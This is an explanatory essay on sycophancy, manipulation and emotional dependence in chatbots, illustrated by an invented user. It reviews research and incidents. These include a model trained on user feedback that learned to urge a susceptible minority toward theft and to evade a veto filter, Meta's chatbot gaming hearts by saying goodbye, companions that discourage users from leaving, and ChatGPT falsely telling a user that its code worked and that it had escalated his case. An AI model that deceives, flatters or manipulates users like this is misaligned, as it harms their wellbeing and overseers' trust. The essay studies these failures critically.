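Carroll and colleagues' attempted solution, ParetoUD, allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the system at least as good as its absence. Among the policies that pass this test, it then excludes any policy if another would be better for one version of the person and no worse for the rest. If having no chatbot is worth zero, the honest chatbot passes because both versions of Owen give it 3.5, and the flattering chatbot fails because Owen in spring gives it −2.

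That is the right answer, but it is fragile. If getting used to flattery would make Owen find honest replies irritating and score them at −0.1, five sessions would come to −0.5 and the honest version would fail too. Although the honest version would never get him used to flattery, the rule counts every version of Owen that some possible policy could produce. The only policy left would be to have no chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same model, also calls the criterion highly conservative and says it would probably often recommend inaction in practice.

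Another possible remedy is to limit how far ahead the system optimises. A short horizon can remove the incentive to influence the user, as with the feed of angry politics and with Bob, where two steps were too few to make converting him worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues studied a simple class of cases in which the person can change only once and cannot change back. They proved that if the changed person would yield a higher average score over the long run, real-time reward always favours changing them once the system looks far enough ahead.

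However, a short horizon also misses harm that arrives late. Clickbait gets the next click but gradually destroys the reader's trust, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon helps if the harm eventually lowers the score, as it does with clickbait, because disappointed readers click less. But Owen comes back more often as he becomes more dependent, so the flattering version's lead grows from 0.1 after one session to 12.5 over the whole expected run.

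### What this adds to the argument about scope

This is the best technical argument for the alignment framing, because it doesn't assume that the company is greedy. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even a developer who cared only about users' welfare would not know how to avoid unwanted influence without giving up much of what makes the system useful. Commercial pressure worsens the problem, but removing that pressure would not solve it. Their conclusion strengthens Gabriel's doubt about solving the technical problem first and choosing the values later, as Christiano's 2022 argument requires.

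Christiano could reply that by "want" he had always meant an idealised version of what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could ever learn what that version is. Developers would have to either correct Owen's ratings for all his biases, which requires an accurate model of those biases, or put him into a state of mind free of them. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2015 essay by Christiano, among other sources, on the first approach.

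The same analysis also gives the other side some support. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she favours it once she is energised. They give this example exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would be appalled by what happens to Bob, so no rule based only on the scores can get both cases right.

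A chatbot that urges a reluctant Owen to go out with his friends on a Thursday resembles Diana's trainer, and one that flatters him into staying resembles Bob's recommender. To prefer the first, somebody has to make the ethical judgement that an evening with friends is better for him, or at least that he should have the final word on his own terms. Under Christiano's argument, customers, regulators and legislators would make that judgement.

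The paper does not show how often chatbots change their users in this way. Its deliberately tiny examples prove only that each objective can fail. It also assumes that the system knows exactly what each version of a person prefers and how one version becomes another, which no developer knows about Owen. Several definitions compare the system with one that does nothing, but for a chatbot that could mean staying silent, being dull, or never having been downloaded by Owen. Carroll and colleagues were still cautiously optimistic, because people usually help their friends acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

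### The experiment with simulated users

Companies had become interested in training chatbots directly on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, as well as on the judgements of paid raters. These reactions are free and reflect what customers like. In a narrower experiment later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model would learn if some users rewarded answers that were bad for them (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

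They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. The procedure went as follows:

1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Some simulated users wanted therapy-style support, some were booking a ticket or a table, some were wondering whether to try something risky, and some had political questions.
2. The model under training replied. Conversations lasted one or two turns.
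3. A language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
4. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down.
5. They trained the model to make the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely, using a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and then repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

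Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drinking, theft and violence in users who wanted approval for them. It told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that taking medicines from work to sell was a clever plan, and advised her on how to keep the inventory looking right. The model also learned to tell customers that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. Harmful behaviour also increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

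In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Users in one group had profiles implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The other users had independent-minded profiles and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

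This would be hard to notice from outside. If 2% of users were susceptible, someone who read 30 random conversations would have about a 55% chance of seeing none from a susceptible user. The model also did not need an explicit label. In a further test, half of the users were susceptible, and their profiles differed from the others only in saying that they liked red instead of blue. The model learned to use the colour. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to infer the type of user from the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

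### The remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to each round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they improved the model's results on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have believed the remedy had worked.

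The tests were poor at detecting harmful behaviour anyway. Models that had learned to encourage theft often scored about the same as before training, and the differences in scores disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. A test made up of generic, neutrally worded questions will seldom trigger behaviour that a model shows only to a few users.

The researchers also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. They tried four versions of this filter. It often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking conversations, it changed the deception from lying about completed bookings to discouraging people from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This was much harder for the filter to detect, even though its instructions described the deception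 it was supposed to catch.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This may not show self-deception, because the researchers needed an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### How much the simulation can support

The experiment used models that were small even for 2024. A more lasting limitation is that the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses themselves, so the experiment shows that training can find and exploit a weakness present in a small part of the population, but not how common such a weakness is. Williams and colleagues replied that their argument requires only a few people who reward answers that harm them. That assumption seems modest, given that Cheng and colleagues' participants later rated a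 flattering chatbot more highly, although rating flattery highly is very different from rewarding advice to steal medicines.

The simulation also left out how users become dependent, which is the part that matters most for Owen. Its susceptible users were gullible or overdependent from the first message, so the chatbot exploited dependence it had not caused. Most conversations were too short for anybody's preferences to change. The researchers therefore named the behaviour "feedback gaming" and kept the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in a person. They also tried optimising over conversations of up to ten steps, where Carroll's model might lead one to expect more harm, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The two 2024 papers fit together less closely than they seem to, because one describes an incentive to change people over time and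 the other demonstrates manipulation of people who stay the same.

Dividing users into two fixed groups may also be misleading. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that susceptibility varied with how a model framed its message. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, and some effects were still present a week later. It concludes that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed trait. Owen might give sensible feedback on most evenings and reward flattery only when a friend has cancelled. A chatbot could then learn to target such moments in many people's lives, and counting vulnerable people would underestimate how many it affects.

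### What happened with real users

Williams and colleagues did not test their models on people, partly because it would have been expensive and ethically questionable. Meta ran the closest large experiment the following year, but its aim was to make the Meta AI chatbot more popular. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the chatbot on the "Love" reactions that users could attach to its replies.

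Users gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with continued use. A new user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

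They then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more, a rise from about 1.0 to 1.28 per thousand replies. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where emotional dependence would be most worrying. The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the milder version and 16% in the stronger one, and the safety score also fell somewhat.

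The reward hacking that followed was almost the opposite of what Owen's case would suggest. People often gave a heart as they were leaving, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the stronger version, which sometimes said it in every message to a user who was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on what users like does not necessarily produce a chatbot that tries to keep them talking, and the result depends a good deal on which reaction a company rewards. Still, Han and colleagues suggested retention and trust as signals for future work, and training on retention would not reward a chatbot for saying goodbye.

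Their study confirms that a company can change a chatbot's manner in production by training on users' reactions, and that the model will find shortcuts. It neither confirms nor refutes the finding about the 2%, because they did not look for manipulation of a susceptible minority, and an average over a million prompts would probably have hidden it. They also did not measure dependence.

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of real conversations by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, offers more direct evidence of what users reward. The researchers looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential. But among conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The researchers also tested a reward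 model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. These findings are correlations, and users may simply have liked being able to hand over a decision, but they lend some support to the 2024 results from simulated users.

The same study includes real cases that resemble the choice between the two Owens. In about 50 cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted, and often regretted it immediately, some writing that the message "wasn't me". In about 50 others, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and acted on them. Most of these people kept believing the theories. A developer who asked users afterwards how things had gone would learn about the harm in the first group but would record most of the second group as satisfied.

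The simulations could not show whether manipulation works on people, but other experiments have tested this. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), Sabour and colleagues gave chatbot advisers based on GPT-4o a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Satisfaction ratings may therefore miss successful manipulation. However, the researchers gave these advisers their objective, whereas Williams and colleagues' models had learned the behaviour through training. A study of 10,101 people, cited in the same paper, found that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it succeeds, so counting manipulative replies is a poor way to measure harm.

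The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists sycophancy as a major form of reward hacking. By then, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 had made the problem familiar to people outside research.

Some newer work tries to fix the reward itself. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds on Meta's idea of learning from real users, but predicts several behaviours over several periods instead of a single reaction. A developer can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and make that behaviour lower the model's score. In Owen's case, the developer could predict separately whether he will like a reply, whether he will return the next day and whether he will still be coming every night in three months. Somebody at the company would then have to decide whether the last of these should raise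 or lower the score.

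## Early 2025: the proposal to treat relationships with users as part of alignment

In early 2025, five researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Safety Institute and elsewhere proposed that alignment should cover the relationship a person forms with a chatbot. Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel, Chris Summerfield, Bertie Vidgen and Scott Hale made the case in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* ("affective" means to do with emotions). They argue that telling whether a companion or assistant is aligned requires looking at how it and its user influence each other over months, not just reading its answers one at a time.

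### A target that moves

As Kirk and colleagues describe it, ordinary alignment has two parts. People specify what they want, then they judge whether the system delivers it and correct it if it doesn't. A close relationship with a chatbot can interfere with both parts by changing what Owen wants, as in Carroll and colleagues' model, and how he judges what he gets. Owen would probably ask for reasons if a stranger told him that his friends were selfish, but he may just give a high rating when the chatbot he has talked to every night since spring says the same thing. Kirk and colleagues cite research showing that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. A developer who trains on Owen's ratings is then relying on judgments the chatbot has already influenced, and collecting more ratings from him won't fix that.

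For Kirk and colleagues, a relationship of this kind depends on whether the user perceives one. Heavy use alone does not create it. People in the UK spend almost five hours a day on their phones without regarding them as companions, and few feel close to the recommender system that picks their videos. Yet even a chatbot that runs on simple rules, such as ELIZA from the 1960s, can give the impression of a relationship. The secretary of ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

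They expected the impression to grow stronger as chatbots remembered more about their users and did more for them. In early 2025 most conversations still began with no memory of earlier ones, so their argument was partly about future products.

Kirk and colleagues also argue that if people's goals increasingly take shape in conversation with AI, safety work must pay as much attention to the psychology of these relationships as to technical methods of alignment. Their argument shows that existing methods neglect how these goals change, but not that the omission deserves equal attention. That depends on how much harm it does, which they do not estimate. Their claim that their agenda complements existing work rather than competing with it is easier to accept.

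Others soon took up the term. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, lists as an open question whether anyone can build informative metrics for socioaffective alignment.

### Social reward hacking

Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for when a system uses social and emotional cues to win short-term reward in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. The reward might be a longer conversation, a more personal disclosure or a better rating. The term combines the older idea of reward hacking with that of social engineering, in which a fraudster wins someone's trust to get their information or money.

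Their definition judges hacking by the user's wellbeing. If Owen's company wanted long sessions and got them, this is still social reward hacking, though it is not ordinary reward hacking. The term is therefore easier to apply, since nobody has to find out what the company wanted. But it also builds wellbeing-inclusive alignment into a term that sounds like a technical fault, and a defender of intent alignment could fairly object to that. Kirk and colleagues accept that such behaviour can come from deliberate engineering as well as from training. They worry most about cases that neither the system nor the user intended, because there is no adversary to guard against.

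### Companions that discourage leaving, and systems that resist shutdown

Kirk and colleagues' boldest comparison is with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify a system or shut it down without it resisting. They argue that a companion breaks this principle when it uses emotional tactics to stop a user from ending the relationship. Replika's chatbots have directly dissuaded people from deleting the app. Even without such tactics, they add, a system optimised to arouse strong emotions can be very hard to give up.

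Suppose Owen tells a chatbot he is deleting the app, and it replies that it would be lost without him. A reply like this makes it harder for a person to stop using a system they have decided to quit. Researchers could test for this much as they test for resistance to shutdown, by telling the system that its use is about to end and recording what it does.

But corrigibility was mainly meant to protect the company's control, not Owen's, and the company can still switch the chatbot off. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, notes that the provider determines how a companion responds, can change this without the companion's consent, and can end it altogether. Current systems cannot resist this. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed sexually explicit role-play in an update, and users found their companions "cold" and "distant". These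 users suffered because the company had so much control. Lange concludes that better behaviour, alignment or safety cannot by themselves solve the moral problem. A companion could treat Owen impeccably for a year and then change completely in an update, and nobody inside the relationship would have to answer to him for it.

A clinging reply is also weak evidence that a system is trying to preserve itself, because the reply may come from a company's design choices or from the role the chatbot is playing. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues give the example of a chatbot telling a user "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday". They attribute such features to commercial incentives. They also hold companies responsible for foreseeable harm, even when nobody could have predicted the particular reply, because companies can monitor conversations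 and alter a chatbot after release. An example of role-playing appears in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), where a woman recalls that when she mentioned plans to dress up for a party, her companion told her not to wear the dress. The companion was a user-made character based on someone in a book who had a mental illness.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions respond supportively when a user wants to stop using them, and that designers let relationships end naturally. The companion might even end the relationship itself, to pursue other interests. A product team could do much of this without progress on corrigibility, as long as the company was not also training the chatbot to draw users back.

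The comparison is more convincing when applied to users as a group. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* also warns that users' empathy for AI companions may create pressure to grant the companions rights, whether or not their designers think this is justified. If millions of attached users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, a company might hesitate to withdraw a model it knew to be faulty. The model would then be hard to shut down even though it had not resisted, which would matter even to researchers who care only about catastrophic risk. This scenario is speculative, and in the cases Lange describes the companies made their changes anyway.

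### Three dilemmas for Owen's chatbot

If Owen's momentary wishes are a poor guide, the chatbot needs a different goal. Kirk and colleagues use Basic Psychological Needs Theory, according to which people do well when they feel competent, make their own choices and feel connected to others. They pair each need with a dilemma. The replies here are invented.

Suppose Owen asks a chatbot to write a message to Sam, a friend he has avoided since a quarrel. The chatbot could write one in a second, and Owen would rate it highly. Or it could reply, "Happy to. You said in May that you wanted to get better at these, so do you want to try the first line?" Owen would then put up with some irritation now for a skill he may want later. Kirk and colleagues discuss such "friction by design", but they leave open how to weigh a user's present interests against his future ones. If Owen is exhausted and Sam is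 waiting, the chatbot should probably just write the message.

In September Owen announces that he was never really a group person. He may have discovered something about himself, or he may think this because a chatbot agreed with every complaint he made about his friends. The dilemma concerns the boundary between self and system. The chatbot might say, "Maybe so, but I've taken your side against them since June. What did you like about Thursdays when you still went?" That question would influence him too, but saying nothing would leave months of agreement uncorrected. Kirk and colleagues want Owen's choices to be authentically his own, and they admit that it is hard to distinguish a legitimate change of mind from undue influence.

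Then Sam invites Owen to the pub, and Owen tells the chatbot he would rather stay in and talk. "Go, even for an hour. We can talk tomorrow" is surely a good answer for Owen, but it would be useless to someone who is housebound and harmful to someone whose only invitation comes from a bully. This is the dilemma between relationships with AI and relationships with people. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to AI, so a chatbot that comforts a lonely person may also start a cycle in which that person sees even less of other people.

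The theory lists three needs but doesn't rank them. Urging Owen to go out serves his need for connection but interferes somewhat with his freedom to decide for himself, and somebody still has to judge whether that is justified.

### The earlier search for a minimum standard

Gabriel had already worked on a less ambitious answer with Manzini, Keeling and others in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024). They looked for requirements that every relationship with an AI assistant should meet, while leaving people free to decide what they wanted beyond that. They took four values from human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care.

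Not every evening with the assistant has to benefit Owen, but there is a presumption against a relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. Flourishing concerns his development over time, which an assistant that always agrees with him could hold back. To protect autonomy, Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers never deliberately design an assistant to create emotional dependence, and that they test for dependence even when they didn't intend it. They suggest that developers learn from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance. They also doubt that accepting terms and conditions on the first day is enough, because a user cannot foresee what the relationship will become.

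The developer has a duty to care for users, because the assistant can only simulate concern. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who relies on an assistant to get around a city and so never registers for a public programme that would help her. If the company discontinues the assistant, she is left without help, even if she feels no attachment to it. They call this material dependence, and they think the company should take steps to protect her before it withdraws the service.

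This framework draws on both sides of the dispute. Alignment researchers could test for unintended dependence. But a ban on designing for dependence and a duty to customers when a service closes are rules of business conduct, and a company could not comply with them just by training a better model.

### The objection from paternalism

Some people like the features that worry these researchers. Manzini and colleagues quote a companion user who was glad that a robot came without family, children or friends to deal with, and who said, "I'm in control, and I can do what I want". In *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of young adults' views on love between humans and AI, one participant complained that AI encouraging positive mental health sometimes "doesn't align with what I actually want".

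Adults may live alone, join a silent religious order or spend every evening on a solitary hobby, and we don't expect the companies that sell hobby equipment to intervene. A developer that trains its chatbot to encourage people to socialise has decided that socialising is better for them. It decides this for a great many people at once, knowing only what each has chosen to type, and its users cannot vote it out. Manzini and colleagues share the concern, warning against assistants that paternalistically make decisions at odds with a user's own view of their interests.

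The objection is strong against a chatbot that locks Owen out at nine o'clock. It is much weaker against a developer that stops rewarding flattery, because that change makes no decisions for him. The developer also has no neutral option, since training on approval shapes what users come to want. But some adults will knowingly ask for a flattering companion, and in those cases the objection is strong again.

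The usual reply is that the standard should be what a user would endorse on reflection, not the developer's idea of a good life. This is close to the idealised "want" that Christiano offered his critics. Manzini and colleagues distinguish revealed from informed preferences, much as Gabriel does, and Kirk and colleagues want tools that help users recognise patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse if they knew about them.

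Under this reply, a developer can treat people differently even when their usage looks identical. Owen has twice tried to cut back, so he already rejects part of his own behaviour, and a chatbot that helps him stop is doing what he wants. Ruth, another invented user, is 68 and talks to a companion chatbot for just as long. She has thought about it, discussed it with her daughter and decided that she is happy. On this view, the developer should leave her alone, even if all its staff find her evenings sad.

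But Ruth did her thinking after two years with the companion. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) describes "affective self-alienation", in which a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the system's influence more than her own history. The new feelings seem authentic to her. Emotions also affect what people notice, so she may no longer notice what she has stopped caring about. More information and time would not necessarily help, because she would consider the information with the same altered feelings.

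Asking her before she starts can be unreliable because people's first wishes can be mistaken too, as Carroll and colleagues showed. Asking her after a month without the companion can also be unreliable, because she may miss it too badly to judge well. It is better to ask about the influence itself. Owen may no longer miss his friends, but we can still tell him that the chatbot learned to agree with him because agreement earned high ratings, and ask whether he is content to have changed his mind that way. If he is horrified, we have learned of an objection that we could not have seen from his satisfaction alone.

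If he shrugs, we haven't learned much. But marriages, schools and religions also shape how people reflect, and we don't usually conclude that a contented wife or monk cannot judge their own life. So the possibility that the companion influenced Ruth is not enough reason to set aside her considered opinion. A developer would need evidence of how it influenced her, and should be more reluctant to override her than to help Owen do what he is already trying to do.

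### Affective safety as a separate category

Ifländer and colleagues go further and propose a category called affective safety, covering risks that exist only because humans are emotional beings. They argue that these risks arise even in systems that are "otherwise aligned", and that an effect can count as an affective harm "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". The category is much wider than emotional dependence, and includes software that misreads the emotions of particular social groups, recommender systems that worsen distress, and harm to third parties. In Owen's case, the third parties are the friends who lost him, none of whom had consented to the risk.

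Ifländer and colleagues say that Kirk and colleagues go further than anyone else within alignment. But they object that socioaffective alignment still focuses on how a system should relate to its user over time, when the first task is to decide which emotional effects are impermissible. A developer that treats a user's wellbeing as one goal among several can trade a little of it for a more helpful chatbot. If there is a limit on how much dependence a chatbot may cause, exceeding it could be a reason not to release the chatbot, however well it performs otherwise. This example is an inference, because Ifländer and colleagues do not say where any limit should lie.

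The proposal is more specific about measurement. Most open safety datasets concern dangerous, toxic or biased content, and most tests judge single replies. Each reply Owen received could be unobjectionable on its own. Testers would therefore need long conversations, simulated or real, and measures of dependence and lost autonomy that do not rely only on what users report at the time. Developers would also need training signals for wellbeing that do not yet exist.

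The change would also affect law. Rules on emotional harm from chatbots mostly apply to companion products, whereas a category defined by effects would also cover general assistants and recommender systems. Ifländer and colleagues doubt that reminding people they are talking to a machine helps much, and conclude that safeguards would have to prevent emotional attachment from forming. That conclusion goes too far, because Nguyen and colleagues had good reason to distinguish attachment from harm. A rule that prevented attachment to solve Owen's problem would also take away Ruth's companion.

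Whether an "otherwise aligned" system can do this kind of harm depends on the definition of alignment. Under intent alignment it can, because the company may have wanted exactly the chatbot it got. Under wellbeing-inclusive alignment, a chatbot that damages Owen's lasting interests is not aligned, so the proposed category overlaps heavily with alignment.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, treat the problem as part of alignment. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, they argue that training should take account of long-term effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and agency. They concede that alignment is only one of many points of intervention, and that present training methods are not the only cause of these harms. Both they and Ifländer and colleagues need many of the same things, above all a way to detect harm that builds up over months. With a separate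 category, people who study dependence would not have to argue with people who study deception over what "alignment" means, but both groups would still want the same testers in the weeks before a release.

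## April 2025 to 2026: the flattering GPT-4o update and three explanations of it

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's testers said that the behaviour of a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people heavily. The company published an unusually detailed account of the mistake, and journalists later interviewed the staff involved. People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what kind of failure it was.

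### How the update came about

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a final stage of training in which several reward signals score the model's responses on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The April update added another signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

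In an invented example, someone tells a chatbot that he wants to leave his job and open a café. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once the main signal's weight falls below two thirds, even though that signal still favours the honest answer as much as before.

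In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but it would not necessarily help Owen, who could be satisfied with his chatbot for years while seeing nobody else.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, and an A/B test with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model to judge its manner, in what the company calls a "vibe check". The automated test results looked good and the A/B users liked the model. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

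Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

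OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The old prompt had told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid flattery. A full rollback began on Monday and took about a day.

But the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

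### Allan Brooks's three weeks

On 6 May 2025, about a week after the rollback, Allan Brooks, whose son had just shown him a video about pi, asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Brooks was a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, with no history of mental illness. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times report, uses his chat history to reconstruct what followed.

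When Brooks remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and it replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". It encouraged him to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. The programs it wrote to prove this made little progress, but it falsely told him they had worked. On its advice, he warned the National Security Agency and others.

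He spent 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. He skipped meals, slept too little and neglected his work. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. He then described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

Brooks's case is mainly one of delusion, and whether it also counts as user dependence is debatable. The conversation displaced his work, his sleep and above all his judgement, since he kept asking the chatbot whether its own claims were true. But he stopped once he learned that they were false, whereas Owen knows how his chatbot use affects his evenings and still cannot stop. Brooks's three weeks look more like the "epistemic rabbit hole" than like emotional dependence, although he did name the chatbot Lawrence.

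Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. One of the worst passages he describes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) came after the delusion had collapsed. Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the conversation, and some hours later it said the case had been marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which at first sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

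Adler also ran the transcripts through classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, which OpenAI had built for research with MIT and made public. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that they labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness". These percentages would be more informative alongside figures for ordinary conversations, since a chatbot also agrees a lot when helping someone plan a dinner. Still, OpenAI had a tool that could have drawn attention to this conversation. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the company had not connected the classifiers to the rest of its safety work. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of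 ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read parts of the transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors, who continue the story so far. By midnight on the first day, the story was already about world-changing mathematics, and advice to get some sleep would not have fit it. She thought a memory feature introduced in February might have made this worse, because a new chat no longer started afresh.

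The reporters also gave excerpts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to Claude Opus 4, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Both continued much as ChatGPT had, so Gemini seems to have rescued Brooks because he described the whole theory to it at once, in a fresh conversation. The reporters used the developers' interface, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a benchmarking audit from 2026, notes that researchers almost never test the chat apps people use, and directly compares those apps with the developers' interface.

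### GPT-5, and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025. It had trained the model not to agree too readily, using examples that would normally lead to too much agreement. On prompts designed to draw out flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote the prompts and did the scoring itself, and the figures don't show how often either model flattered people in ordinary use, or how either behaved in a conversation as long as Brooks's. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction.

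Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt that they had lost a friend. After they protested against the removal of GPT-4o, OpenAI brought it back. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, and users protested again. By then 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

The protests show that many people valued GPT-4o, but not how many depended on it. Researchers have since tried to measure that. A novelist who liked its prose might have protested as loudly as someone who had no other company. Its agreeable manner had presumably helped some of the people who missed it, while others, like Owen, may have kept using it because of a quality that was bad for them.

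OpenAI's commercial position was also weakening. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Customers could already choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "candid".

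### Behaviour that nobody intended

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would cause human extinction. They discuss cases like Brooks's in the book's online supplement, and they deny that the harm to users is what makes those cases relevant. Their argument in If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis* runs roughly as follows:

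1. Asked in the abstract, ChatGPT readily agrees that it should not drive people towards psychosis, and can explain how to avoid doing so.
2. In long conversations with people who are losing touch with reality, it flatters them and encourages their delusions anyway.
3. OpenAI did not want this, and it failed to stop it despite months of bad publicity.
4. So training can give a model drives that its developers did not choose, and knowing what is right does not make the model do it.
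5. It would be dangerous to give great power to a system with such drives, however well it treats most people at present.

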